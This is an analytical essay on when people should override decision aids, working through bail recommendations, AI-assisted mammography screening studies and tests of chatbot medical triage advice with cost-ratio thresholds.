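An observer who looked only at cases where the tool recommends detention couldn't distinguish the second judge from the third or fourth. Comparing all three columns would distinguish them, but this requires withholding recommendations at random, as the Wisconsin trial did, and estimating the risk of defendants whom the judge nearly released or nearly detained.

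Thresholds alone can't distinguish the effect of a penalty from that of a mistaken view of the tool. A judge who trusts the tool too much will look like the third judge, and one who trusts it too little, as most laboratory participants did, will look like the fifth. To help separate the two effects, judges could record their estimate of the defendant's risk before and after seeing the recommendation. If a judge estimates the risk at 15% and still detains the defendant, the judge's threshold must be below 15%, whatever they think of the tool. Researchers could also vary who sees the override while keeping the information the same, as Almog did with AI use.

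In Wisconsin, the judge's disagreements were already lopsided when the recommendations were hidden, at 57% against 15%. A penalty for overriding can't explain that, because the judge had nothing to override. The judge more likely used a different cost ratio or had better evidence about defendants. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm even at their own release rates, so a difference over costs can't fully explain their disagreements with it. They seem to predict poorly, and agreeing about costs wouldn't fix that.

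Even without a recommendation, a judge's threshold may reflect fear of being blamed for a release. The cost ratio inferred from that threshold would then be higher than the one the judge would defend in public. Comparing the same judge's threshold just before and just after an election would give a rough measure of this fear, if similar defendants came before the court in both periods.

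## Mammograms that software marks as normal or suspicious

Breast screening gives better data than bail on what happens when people go against an aid, because a judge never learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. A radiologist who calls a healthy woman back for more images usually knows within two weeks that she is healthy. Missed cancers take longer to discover, but many are found through symptoms or at the next screening.

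Screening mammograms are X-ray images of the breasts of women who have no symptoms. In Germany's programme for women aged 50 to 69, two radiologists read each woman's images separately. If either suspects cancer, they discuss the case with a senior colleague at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further examination, such as ultrasound. Some recalled women then have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for testing. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI in this programme, reports 42 recalls, 10 biopsies and 6 cancers for every 1,000 women.

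### What a 2% threshold for biopsy implies

Radiologists report breast findings using the American College of Radiology's BI-RADS categories. If a finding has less than a 2% chance of being cancer, the radiologist labels it "probably benign" and checks it again, typically after six months. Above 2%, the radiologist recommends a biopsy. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues report in *BI-RADS v2025* (2026) that the latest edition leaves the overall structure of these categories unchanged.

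Setting 1/(1 + cost ratio) equal to 2% gives a cost ratio of 49. The convention therefore implies that leaving a cancer for another six months is 49 times as harmful as an unneeded biopsy. *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?* (Burnside, Chhatwal and Alagoz, 2012) traces the 2% threshold to studies showing that a few specific kinds of finding were cancer less than 2% of the time and that doctors could safely watch them. Radiologists later applied the same figure to every kind of finding, and nobody derived it by comparing the two harms.

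Burnside and colleagues then tested the figure with a model. For each year, the model calculates whether a biopsy or another mammogram a year later would give a woman with a given risk of cancer more quality-adjusted years of life. A benign biopsy subtracts two weeks from that total at age 40, rising steadily to four weeks at age 100. The best threshold was 2% for women between 42 and 75, 1% for younger women and 3% to 5% for older women, who have fewer years to gain from early treatment.

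At age 55, a benign biopsy is equivalent to losing two and a half weeks of life, so a ratio of 49 means that passing over a cancer is equivalent to losing about two years and four months. The true ratio could be as high as 99, because the model uses whole percentages. Its threshold of 2% means that biopsy is better at 2% and worse at 1%. The model also leaves out the six-month check that the convention recommends. A woman who considers a biopsy twice as bad as the convention assumes has a ratio of 24.5 and a threshold of 3.9%.

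### A lower threshold for recall

The 2% convention applies after a recall. Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, advises against using the "probably benign" category on a screening mammogram before the woman has had further images. At screening, the radiologist is deciding whether to take more images, which does less harm than a biopsy and so needs a lower threshold.

The biopsy convention gives a rough idea of how much lower. In the German study, about 12% of the recalled women who didn't have cancer had a biopsy. An unneeded recall therefore costs 0.12 of a benign biopsy, plus the harm of the recall itself, mainly worry and extra imaging. If a missed cancer is as bad as 49 benign biopsies, and the further examination finds every cancer, the thresholds are:

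| Harm of the recall itself, compared with a benign biopsy | Unneeded recalls that equal one missed cancer | Recall if the chance of cancer is above |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 225 | 0.4% |
| One quarter | 133 | 0.75% |
| One half | 79 | 1.3% |
| Equal | 44 | 2.2% |

These thresholds may still be too high, since a cancer missed at screening usually waits longer than six months for another look.

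### Two labels at twelve German sites

The German study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, Vara MG, tags the least suspicious scans, about 60% of the total, as "normal", and radiologists see this tag before they read the scan. It also marks the roughly 1.5% it scores as most suspicious, but hides this mark at first. If the radiologist judges such a scan unsuspicious, an alert called the "safety net" appears and shows where the suspicious area is. The radiologist then accepts the alert, changing the original judgement, or rejects it. The remaining scans get no label.

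Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists reading the scan used it, and the control group was the other 201,079. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

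The adjustment matters because some radiologists read the "normal" scans with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, so the groups weren't alike. The researchers discovered this during the study and had to change their analysis to compare scans with the same label and the same pair of readers. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher in the AI group (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), so the finding about recalls depends on whether the adjustment worked. A placebo comparison found almost no remaining bias. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

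### What radiologists found when they disagreed with the software

In the AI group, the two labels led to very different results:

| Reason for recall | Recalls | Cancers | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist accepted a safety-net alert | 541 | 204 | 38 |
| Radiologists overrode a "normal" tag | 1,905 | 20 | 1 |
| All other recalls | 9,157 | 1,455 | 16 |

Accepting alerts was right, since 38% is far above any plausible threshold for recall. The figure is 26% even for the 142 invasive cancers alone.

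Recalls of women with "normal" scans found one cancer for every 95 women. That 1% rate is below the 2% threshold for biopsy, but the radiologists were deciding on recall. Only 82 of these women had a biopsy, and 20 of them had cancer. The 2% threshold treats finding one cancer as worth 49 benign biopsies, so finding 20 is worth 980. Subtracting the 62 benign biopsies leaves 918, spread over 1,905 recalls. The overrides were therefore worthwhile on average if a recall itself does less than about half the harm of a benign biopsy. That seems likely to me, but a woman who spends two weeks fearing cancer might disagree.

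Overrides can be worthwhile on average even when some aren't. Across both groups, radiologists found cancer in only 45 of the 262,055 women (0.017%) whose scans the software tagged "normal". To raise that probability to a recall threshold of 0.75%, a radiologist needs to see something about 44 times as probable with cancer as without it. A vague shadow isn't strong enough evidence, but a cluster of typical calcium specks might be. If some cancers among these women went unnoticed, the starting probability is higher and weaker evidence would be enough.

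The tags may also have made radiologists less alert. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had tagged "normal", or 0.23 per 1,000. In the AI group they found 20 among 154,891, or 0.13 per 1,000, although they recalled slightly more of these women. At the control group's rate they would have found 36. The difference is barely larger than chance would produce. It may also have arisen because radiologists who noticed something odd in a "normal" scan switched to the usual software to report it, which would have moved the cancer into the control group.

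Nobody yet knows whether radiologists were right to override the alerts. They rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts the software showed. With a recall threshold of 0.75%, recalling all of these women would have been better than recalling none if at least nine had cancer. Among the accepted alerts, 19% led to a cancer diagnosis. The threshold for accepting an alert should be lower than the recall threshold, because an accepted alert leads first to a consensus conference, and about half of the accepted alerts went no further. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years to see how many cancers the radiologists dismissed.

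### Leaving "normal" scans unread

If overriding a "normal" tag finds so few cancers, a screening programme could stop reading those scans. Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect by assuming nobody had read them. The AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and its recall rate 15% lower. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each "normal" scan, so one reader would need about 1,700 hours to read all of those in the AI group, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers found.

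The result depends on where the designers set the cutoff. In the data that *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* analyses, software ruled out 85,220 scans, of which 223 were from women with cancer. Radiologists had also missed 82 of these cancers, but they had recalled the other 141 women. Those 141 cancers are 0.17% of the scans ruled out, ten times the share of "normal" scans in PRAIM in which radiologists found cancer. Radiologists might recover some of the loss by spending more time on the other scans, which included 66 cancers that they had missed. If they found half of those, the net loss would be 108 cancers.

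A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot has tried leaving low-risk scans unread by radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read only about a third of the scans. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by nearly as much.

### Reading effort in the Swedish trial

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the readers, according to Lund University. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts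 workload* reports that AI-supported screening reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, which implies that about 12% of scans had two readers.

A person therefore still read every scan with a low score. The low score only removed the second reading, which takes time but rarely changes the result when the risk is low. Mistakenly skipping the second reading does less harm than leaving the scan unread, so the software can skip it for many more women.

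Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They focus on interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
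| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than screening without AI, and it did. The 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise), but the increase in sensitivity was statistically significant.

The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found by screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. The figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If all 1.4 extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000, but they fell by 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have appeared after two years or not at all.

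Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women in PRAIM, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to a milk duct and may never spread. Finding a cancer that would never have harmed a woman brings her only the harm of treatment. The cost of a miss should be an average over harmful and harmless cancers, so the cost ratio for following an aid's alerts falls as the aid finds more harmless ones. If half the cancers behind the safety-net alerts were harmless and missing them cost nothing, accepting an alert would still have found a harmful cancer in 19 of every 100 recalls.

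The Swedish figures also suggest that radiologists recalled a woman when her chance of cancer exceeded about 5.5%, both with and without AI. This rough estimate assumes the normal distributions of signal detection theory. Under that assumption, the sensitivity of 73.8% and specificity of 98.5% without AI correspond to a d' of 2.8, and the d' with AI is 3.0. The software seems to have improved the readers' ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue without making them more or less willing to recall women.

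A threshold of 5.5% implies that a missed cancer is only 17 times as bad as an unneeded recall. By the biopsy convention, a missed cancer should count as at least 44 times as bad, even if a recall does as much harm as a biopsy. The ratio may be lower here because the programme has little capacity for recalls or because radiologists allow for harmless cancers. The estimate also depends on the normal distributions being accurate for the rarest readings, where they are least reliable.

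### A stricter first reading when an alert may follow

PRAIM's safety net acts as a second reader, because the radiologist judges the scan first and sees the alert afterwards. Bornefalk (2006), in *Implications of unchanged detection criteria with CAD as second reader of mammograms*, shows that a radiologist with this kind of help should require stronger evidence before recalling a woman at the first reading. (CAD is computer-aided detection, the older name for software that marks suspicious areas.)

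Let p be the chance of cancer after the first reading. Suppose that the aid would flag a share s of the cancers and a share f of the healthy women at this stage, and that the radiologist always accepts its alerts. The expected costs are:

recall now = (1 − p) × C_FA

wait for the aid = p × (1 − s) × C_miss + (1 − p) × f × C_FA

Recalling now is cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > [(1 − f) / (1 − s)] × C_FA / C_miss

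Without the aid, the right-hand side would be C_FA/C_miss. The extra factor is above 1 for any useful aid, so the threshold rises. If the aid is going to raise an alert, the radiologist will recall the woman anyway, so the first decision makes a difference only when the aid would not raise one. Because the absence of an alert is evidence against cancer, the radiologist should make the first decision using the cutoff that would be right after seeing no alert.

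If the aid would flag half of the cancers and 1.5% of healthy women, the factor is about 2, and a recall threshold of 0.75% rises to 1.5%. This assumes that the radiologist accepts every alert, but in PRAIM radiologists accepted 48%. If a radiologist rejects half of all alerts at random, the factor falls to 1.3 and the threshold rises only to 1%. A radiologist who raises the threshold because of the aid and then dismisses its alerts will miss more cancers.

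Bornefalk estimated the effect from a study of 12,860 women. If the radiologists had been stricter at first, they could have made 15% fewer recalls for masses, with a relative loss in sensitivity of about 1.5%. For microcalcifications, the tiny calcium specks that can signal an early cancer, the figures were 7% and 0.2%. Bornefalk treats these numbers as approximate. With about seven recalls for each cancer found, as in PRAIM, stricter reading would avoid about 67 recalls for each cancer missed among masses, and about 235 among microcalcifications. If a missed cancer is as bad as 133 unneeded recalls, being stricter is worthwhile for microcalcifications but not for masses. At the Swedish radiologists' implied ratio of 17, it is worthwhile for both.

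Requiring stronger evidence changes only the reader's cutoff, but searching less carefully lowers the reader's own d'. Changing the cutoff can't restore it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an eye-tracking study in which people who expected computer marks looked at less of the image before the marks appeared.

Reading a mammogram before seeing the software's marks still seems better than seeing them at once. Kunar pasted images of cancers onto normal mammograms and asked untrained volunteers to find them. Volunteers missed fewer cancers overall when the marks appeared after they had searched than when the marks appeared immediately, with no increase in false alarms. In another experiment, volunteers given the choice looked at the marks in only 34% of trials. Each experiment had only about 20 students, and real radiologists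 may behave differently. Kunar's review of earlier studies also found that older CAD systems did little to improve cancer detection in real screening.

### Radiologists who see a probability

A radiologist who sees only "normal" or an alert has to guess how strong the evidence is. With a calibrated probability they don't have to guess, but they still have to combine it with their own reading. The software and the radiologist read the same image, so they may rely on the same features. If they do, a radiologist who treats the two readings as independent counts the same evidence twice.

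This double counting is dangerous when both readings are reassuring. Suppose a woman has been recalled, which in PRAIM meant a 15% chance of cancer. The radiologist sees a smooth, round outline that is six times as probable without cancer as with it, which lowers her chance to 2.8%. Because of the same outline, the AI gives a result that is also six times as probable without cancer as with it. A radiologist who counts both would estimate 0.5% and have her return in six months. If the AI's reading adds nothing new, her chance of cancer is still 2.8%, and by the 2% convention she should have a biopsy.

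### How mock jurors judge a missed alert

A radiologist who overrides an alert also risks a lawsuit if the alert was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at Brown and elsewhere asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge a radiologist being sued by a patient or family. The radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain in one case and an abnormality in the chest in the other. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI.

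AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided against the radiologist:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Chest cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negatives are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positives are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

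Radiologists looked worse when they missed something the AI had found, but got no significant protection when the AI had missed it too. Liability therefore gives them a reason to accept alerts but little reason to accept a "normal", and both effects favour recall. The opposite pressure is weak because a woman recalled unnecessarily has less to sue over. In the general model of personal penalties from the bail cases, liability is a penalty for overriding a "yes" that applies only when the override turns out badly.

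The jurors' reaction alone would not move the threshold far. For a radiologist who cares only about losing in court, an alert in the brain-bleed case makes a miss 1.3 times as costly, because it raises the chance of losing a lawsuit over the miss from 56.3% to 72.9%. A threshold of 2% would fall to about 1.6%. But the experiment starts with a lawsuit already under way. If patients were also three times as likely to sue when the AI had found the problem, the threshold would fall to about 0.5%.

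Whether this pressure helps patients depends on the aid. In PRAIM, at least 9% of the women whose alerts appeared had cancer, so radiologists who accepted more alerts for fear of a lawsuit would probably have made better decisions. With an aid that marks harmless features on most scans, the same fear would lead to many recalls but find very few cancers. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer the resulting anxiety and further tests.

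Telling jurors the AI's error rates made them more lenient, but not always for a good reason. If only 1% of an aid's negatives are wrong, a radiologist who also saw nothing had good grounds for stopping there. But if half of its positives are wrong, a positive still means a 50% chance of a brain bleed, which is far above any sensible threshold for further tests. The jurors seem to have treated a high rate of false alarms as an excuse for ignoring the alarm, as people do when they use a 50% threshold even though a miss does great harm. They may also have given weight to the radiologist's own reading, which is fair if the radiologist looked carefully.

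A follow-up study suggests that jurors care about how carefully the radiologist looked. Penn State describes an experiment in which 282 participants read about a brain bleed that AI flagged but the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. PRAIM's safety net already requires reading both before and after, so its radiologists may be able to reject an alert with less fear of a lawsuit than the first experiment implies.

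## Chatbots that advise going to hospital or waiting

People who describe their symptoms to a chatbot usually lack the training that radiologists and judges draw on when they disagree with an aid, but they can feel their symptoms and notice when they get worse. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a KFF poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor.

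The condition here is an emergency, meaning an illness that needs hospital treatment at once. Acting means going to the emergency department now.

### Sixty written cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it with 60 vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They entered each vignette 16 times, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex, whether something such as poor insurance made care hard to get, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms.

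Each response had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors had already judged which was right. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels, and for the other half only one:

| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
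| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

In all 33 missed emergencies, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. It mostly suggested a routine appointment to the home-care patients and sent none of them to the emergency department. But it sent 22% of the patients who could have waited a day or two there, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency department, which is true only of the home-care patients.

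Comments from friends and relatives had a smaller effect than the abstract suggests. In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, the advice changed in 32 of 240 responses with a comment and 8 of 240 without one. According to the abstract, most changes were toward less urgent care, but only 21 of 40 were, and some of the comments were alarming rather than reassuring. When only one answer was right, comments had no significant effect on how often the chatbot underestimated the urgency.

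### What "wait" means for one user

Here "wait" means any advice other than "go now". Suppose 5% of users have an emergency and everybody else gets a "wait". Of 1,000 users, 50 have an emergency, and the chatbot tells 26 of them to wait. It also tells the 950 others to wait, so the chance of an emergency after a "wait" is 26/976, or 2.7%. The advice only about halves the risk, but a user told to wait still probably has no emergency.

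| Cost ratio | Threshold | Best response to "wait" at 2.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | Wait |
| 10 | 9.1% | Wait |
| 20 | 4.8% | Wait |
| 50 | 2.0% | Go |
| 100 | 1.0% | Go |

The user should override "wait" if a missed emergency is more than about 37 times as bad as a needless visit. Many people would say it is, since a missed emergency can kill and a needless visit takes an evening and some money. But a miss does only the harm caused by the delay. If someone waits, gets worse and goes to hospital three hours later, that harm may be small or great, depending on the illness.

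The chatbot does send some people to hospital needlessly. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reanalysed the vignettes and put its false-alarm rate at about 10%. With that figure, the results for different base rates are:

| Users with an emergency | Chance after "wait" | Override "wait" if the cost ratio is above | Chance after "go now" | Override "go now" if the cost ratio is below |
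|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 173 | 5% | 20 |
| 5% | 3% | 33 | 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 6% | 16 | 35% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 13% | 7 | 55% | 0.8 |

At a base rate of 5%, a user for whom a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit should go to hospital whatever the chatbot advises. A cost ratio of 50 is outside the range in which the chatbot's advice can change the decision. Four in five "go now" answers are wrong at this base rate, but a user should still follow them unless a missed emergency is less than four times as bad as a needless visit.

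Which row applies depends on the person. A healthy 20-year-old with a sore throat probably belongs in the first row or below it. A person with type 1 diabetes who is very thirsty and feels sick may belong in the last row, and has more reason to doubt advice to wait.

### "Within 24–48 hours" and "at home"

Grouping three kinds of advice together as "wait" hides a difference that users can see. Suppose that, of the 1,000 users, 50 have an emergency, 150 need a doctor within 24–48 hours and 800 have something less urgent. Suppose also that none of the 800 get advice to see a doctor that soon. At the error rates in the test, the advice would look like this:

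| Advice | Emergencies | Other users | Chance of an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 24 | 33 | 42% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 26 | 115 | 18% |
| Later, or monitor at home | 0 | 802 | About 0% |

A user who gets the middle advice should go to hospital at once if a missed emergency is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a needless visit. A user told to "monitor at home" has no such reason to override the advice. If the chatbot also gave the middle advice to 40 of the 800, the 18% would fall to 14%, still far above the 3% for "wait" in general.

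The zero in the last row is less certain than it looks because it comes from very few illnesses. But the pattern fits the chatbot's tendency to drift toward the middle of the scale, which Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest may come from a shortage of extreme cases in the training data.

### What the patient knows and the chatbot doesn't

A user with a cost ratio of 25 and a 5% base rate should normally follow both kinds of advice. This user needs evidence only 1.3 times as probable with an emergency as without one to override "wait", but evidence 6.4 times as probable without an emergency as with one to override "go now". A slight sign that something is wrong is therefore enough to justify going to hospital after being told to wait, but feeling a bit better is not enough to justify staying home after being told to go.

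The evidence must be new to the chatbot, however. If a patient has already typed in that they are wheezing, their worry about the wheeze adds no evidence. If they left out a symptom, the easiest remedy is to type it in and ask again.

A change in symptoms since the chatbot's last answer is new evidence too. The emergencies that the chatbot missed were asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Both can start mildly and become deadly. In one answer about asthma, the chatbot treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Someone who can't finish a sentence an hour later should disregard that answer.

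If a patient tells a chatbot about a friend's reassurance and gets milder advice as a result, the patient may count the reassurance twice by mistaking the advice for an independent opinion.

Users can't rely on the chatbot to signal when it is unsure. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked the chatbots to rate their confidence in each answer. About 96% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

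ChatGPT Health sometimes displays a banner with a crisis line when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had thought of a specific method and in 25 of 128 responses to patients who hadn't. A missing banner therefore doesn't mean that someone in such a crisis doesn't need help.

### Why 52% is not the miss rate for real users

The 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes about two patients, and 28 of the 33 misses were in asthma cases. One referee pointed out in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that changing the patient's race or insurance hardly affected the advice, so 16 versions of a vignette are not 16 separate tests. The chatbot missed no emergencies in a further 128 responses to stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Including these lowers the miss rate from 52% to 17%, but neither rate is an average over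 the emergencies people actually have.

Another referee noted that people with a true emergency are more likely to call 911 than to ask a chatbot. This affects the miss rate more than the user's decision. Suppose that 30 of the 50 emergencies are obvious and the chatbot catches them all, while the other 20 are like the asthma and DKA cases and it misses ten of those. If 25 people with obvious emergencies call an ambulance instead, the chatbot's miss rate doubles from 20% to 40%. The chance of an emergency after "wait" stays the same, because those 25 people would have received "go now" anyway.

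OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study's design was "a misleading reflection" of ChatGPT Health's "performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company added that only a limited number of people could use ChatGPT Health at the time, and that it is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The researchers' prompt had told the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

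Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They gave the original vignettes to six other models in four formats, and obtained these results for the four emergency vignettes:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 17% |
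| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

Every low rating for the rewritten cases in free text was "within 24–48 hours". The typical answer to the symptoms-only diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) case was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check. Two language models converted the prose answers to letter ratings and often scored this one as a miss. A doctor who reviewed a sample of such answers thought they were safe. Whether the answer counts as a miss depends on whether the patient checks their glucose and ketones.

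Requiring a letter answer doesn't always improve the chatbots' results. In the team's separate asthma test, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 trials when it had to give a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. The format clearly changes the measured rate, but the experiment can't show how much of the change comes from the advice and how much from the scoring. The team also didn't test ChatGPT Health itself.

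OpenAI's claim that conversation helps is plausible but weakly supported. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models growing portions of conversations between nurses and patients. The models picked out relevant facts from later turns, but the probability they assigned to the correct urgency fell on average as the conversation went on. Hua and colleagues found that when the right step was to ask for more information, models did so in only 33.5% of cases, even when told to be brief, safe and focused on what to do. To benefit from a conversation, users may have to start it themselves.

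### The public with a chatbot

Chatbots may help the public less than their test scores suggest. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants chose among five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

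| | Models alone | People using the models | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Below 34.5% | Better than the model users |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Below 44.2% | No significant difference from the model users |

Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Some errors came from what they told the chatbot. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary information. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of all conversations, and many participants then left it out of their final answer. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

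These results give little support to the idea that untrained people can tell good advice from bad. They don't settle whether patients should override advice to wait, because the participants read about symptoms instead of feeling them, and so lacked a real patient's main advantage. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on tests but don't know whether people using them will do better.

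### Newer models

By the end of 2026, nobody could repeat the original test exactly because, as Yamin and colleagues report, the January version of ChatGPT Health was no longer available. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a July release to American users with newer models, GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) had reported that, in doctors' ratings, GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs than both older models and doctors who wrote their own answers.

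*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how often chatbots understated the urgency of breathing problems. In 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 did so in 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. When Yamin and colleagues gave newer models the original vignettes, models including Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

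The next table shows how these miss rates affect the decision. It assumes a base rate of 5% and holds the false-alarm rate at 10% to isolate the effect of misses.

| Test | Emergencies missed | Chance after "wait" | Override "wait" if the cost ratio is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, asthma and DKA | 52% | 3% | 33 |
| ChatGPT Health, with the textbook emergencies | 17% | 1% | 99 |
| Grok 4.1, breathing problems | 22% | 1.3% | 78 |
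| ChatGPT-5.5, breathing problems | 8% | 0.5% | 214 |
| Newer models on the original vignettes, at worst | 6% | 0.3% | 285 |

If the last row is right, few people should override a "wait" without new evidence. But if the chatbot catches 94% of emergencies and has a false-alarm rate of 28%, only 15% of its "go now" answers would be right. A user should follow one if a missed emergency is more than 5.7 times as bad as a needless visit.

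Some chatbots err much further toward urgency. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, found that language models asked directly about telephone-triage cases gave overly urgent advice in up to half of them. If a chatbot sent half of all non-emergencies to hospital and missed no emergencies, a patient told to go now would have a 9.5% chance of having an emergency. Connecting a model to the guidelines that telephone nurses use cut the share of overly urgent advice to 2% or less.

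A miss rate should also come with a description of how serious the misses are. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), one tool rated 67% of the most urgent emergency patients too low, and another rated 85% too low. The first tool nearly always placed them one level down. The other placed 45% of them at least two levels down, which could mean a much longer wait.

Yamin and colleagues argue that ChatGPT Health's main fault was its cutoff. They asked GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly runs ChatGPT Health, to estimate the probability that each patient needed emergency care, and its estimates separated emergencies from other cases very well. Asking the model to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies caught by roughly 50%, without increasing needless referrals. The cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because the model's estimates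 could have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did at the same false-alarm rate.

Users could try telling the chatbot how many needless hospital visits they would accept to avoid one missed emergency. The more capable GPT and DeepSeek models followed these instructions closely. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but too little, and small models without a reasoning step hardly adjusted. Users who state this tradeoff should not then override the answer to account for it again.

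### If everybody overrode "wait"

At the original error rates, the chatbot would tell 119 of 1,000 users to "go now". If the other 881 also went to hospital, 26 of them would have an emergency, which is about 33 needless visits for each additional emergency found.

According to *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, sending people for more urgent care than they need uses up resources and worsens crowding that harms other patients. Hua and colleagues cite research linking crowded emergency departments to delays and worse outcomes. OpenAI reports that 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. If one in a thousand of them made an extra visit, that would add 300,000 visits a week.

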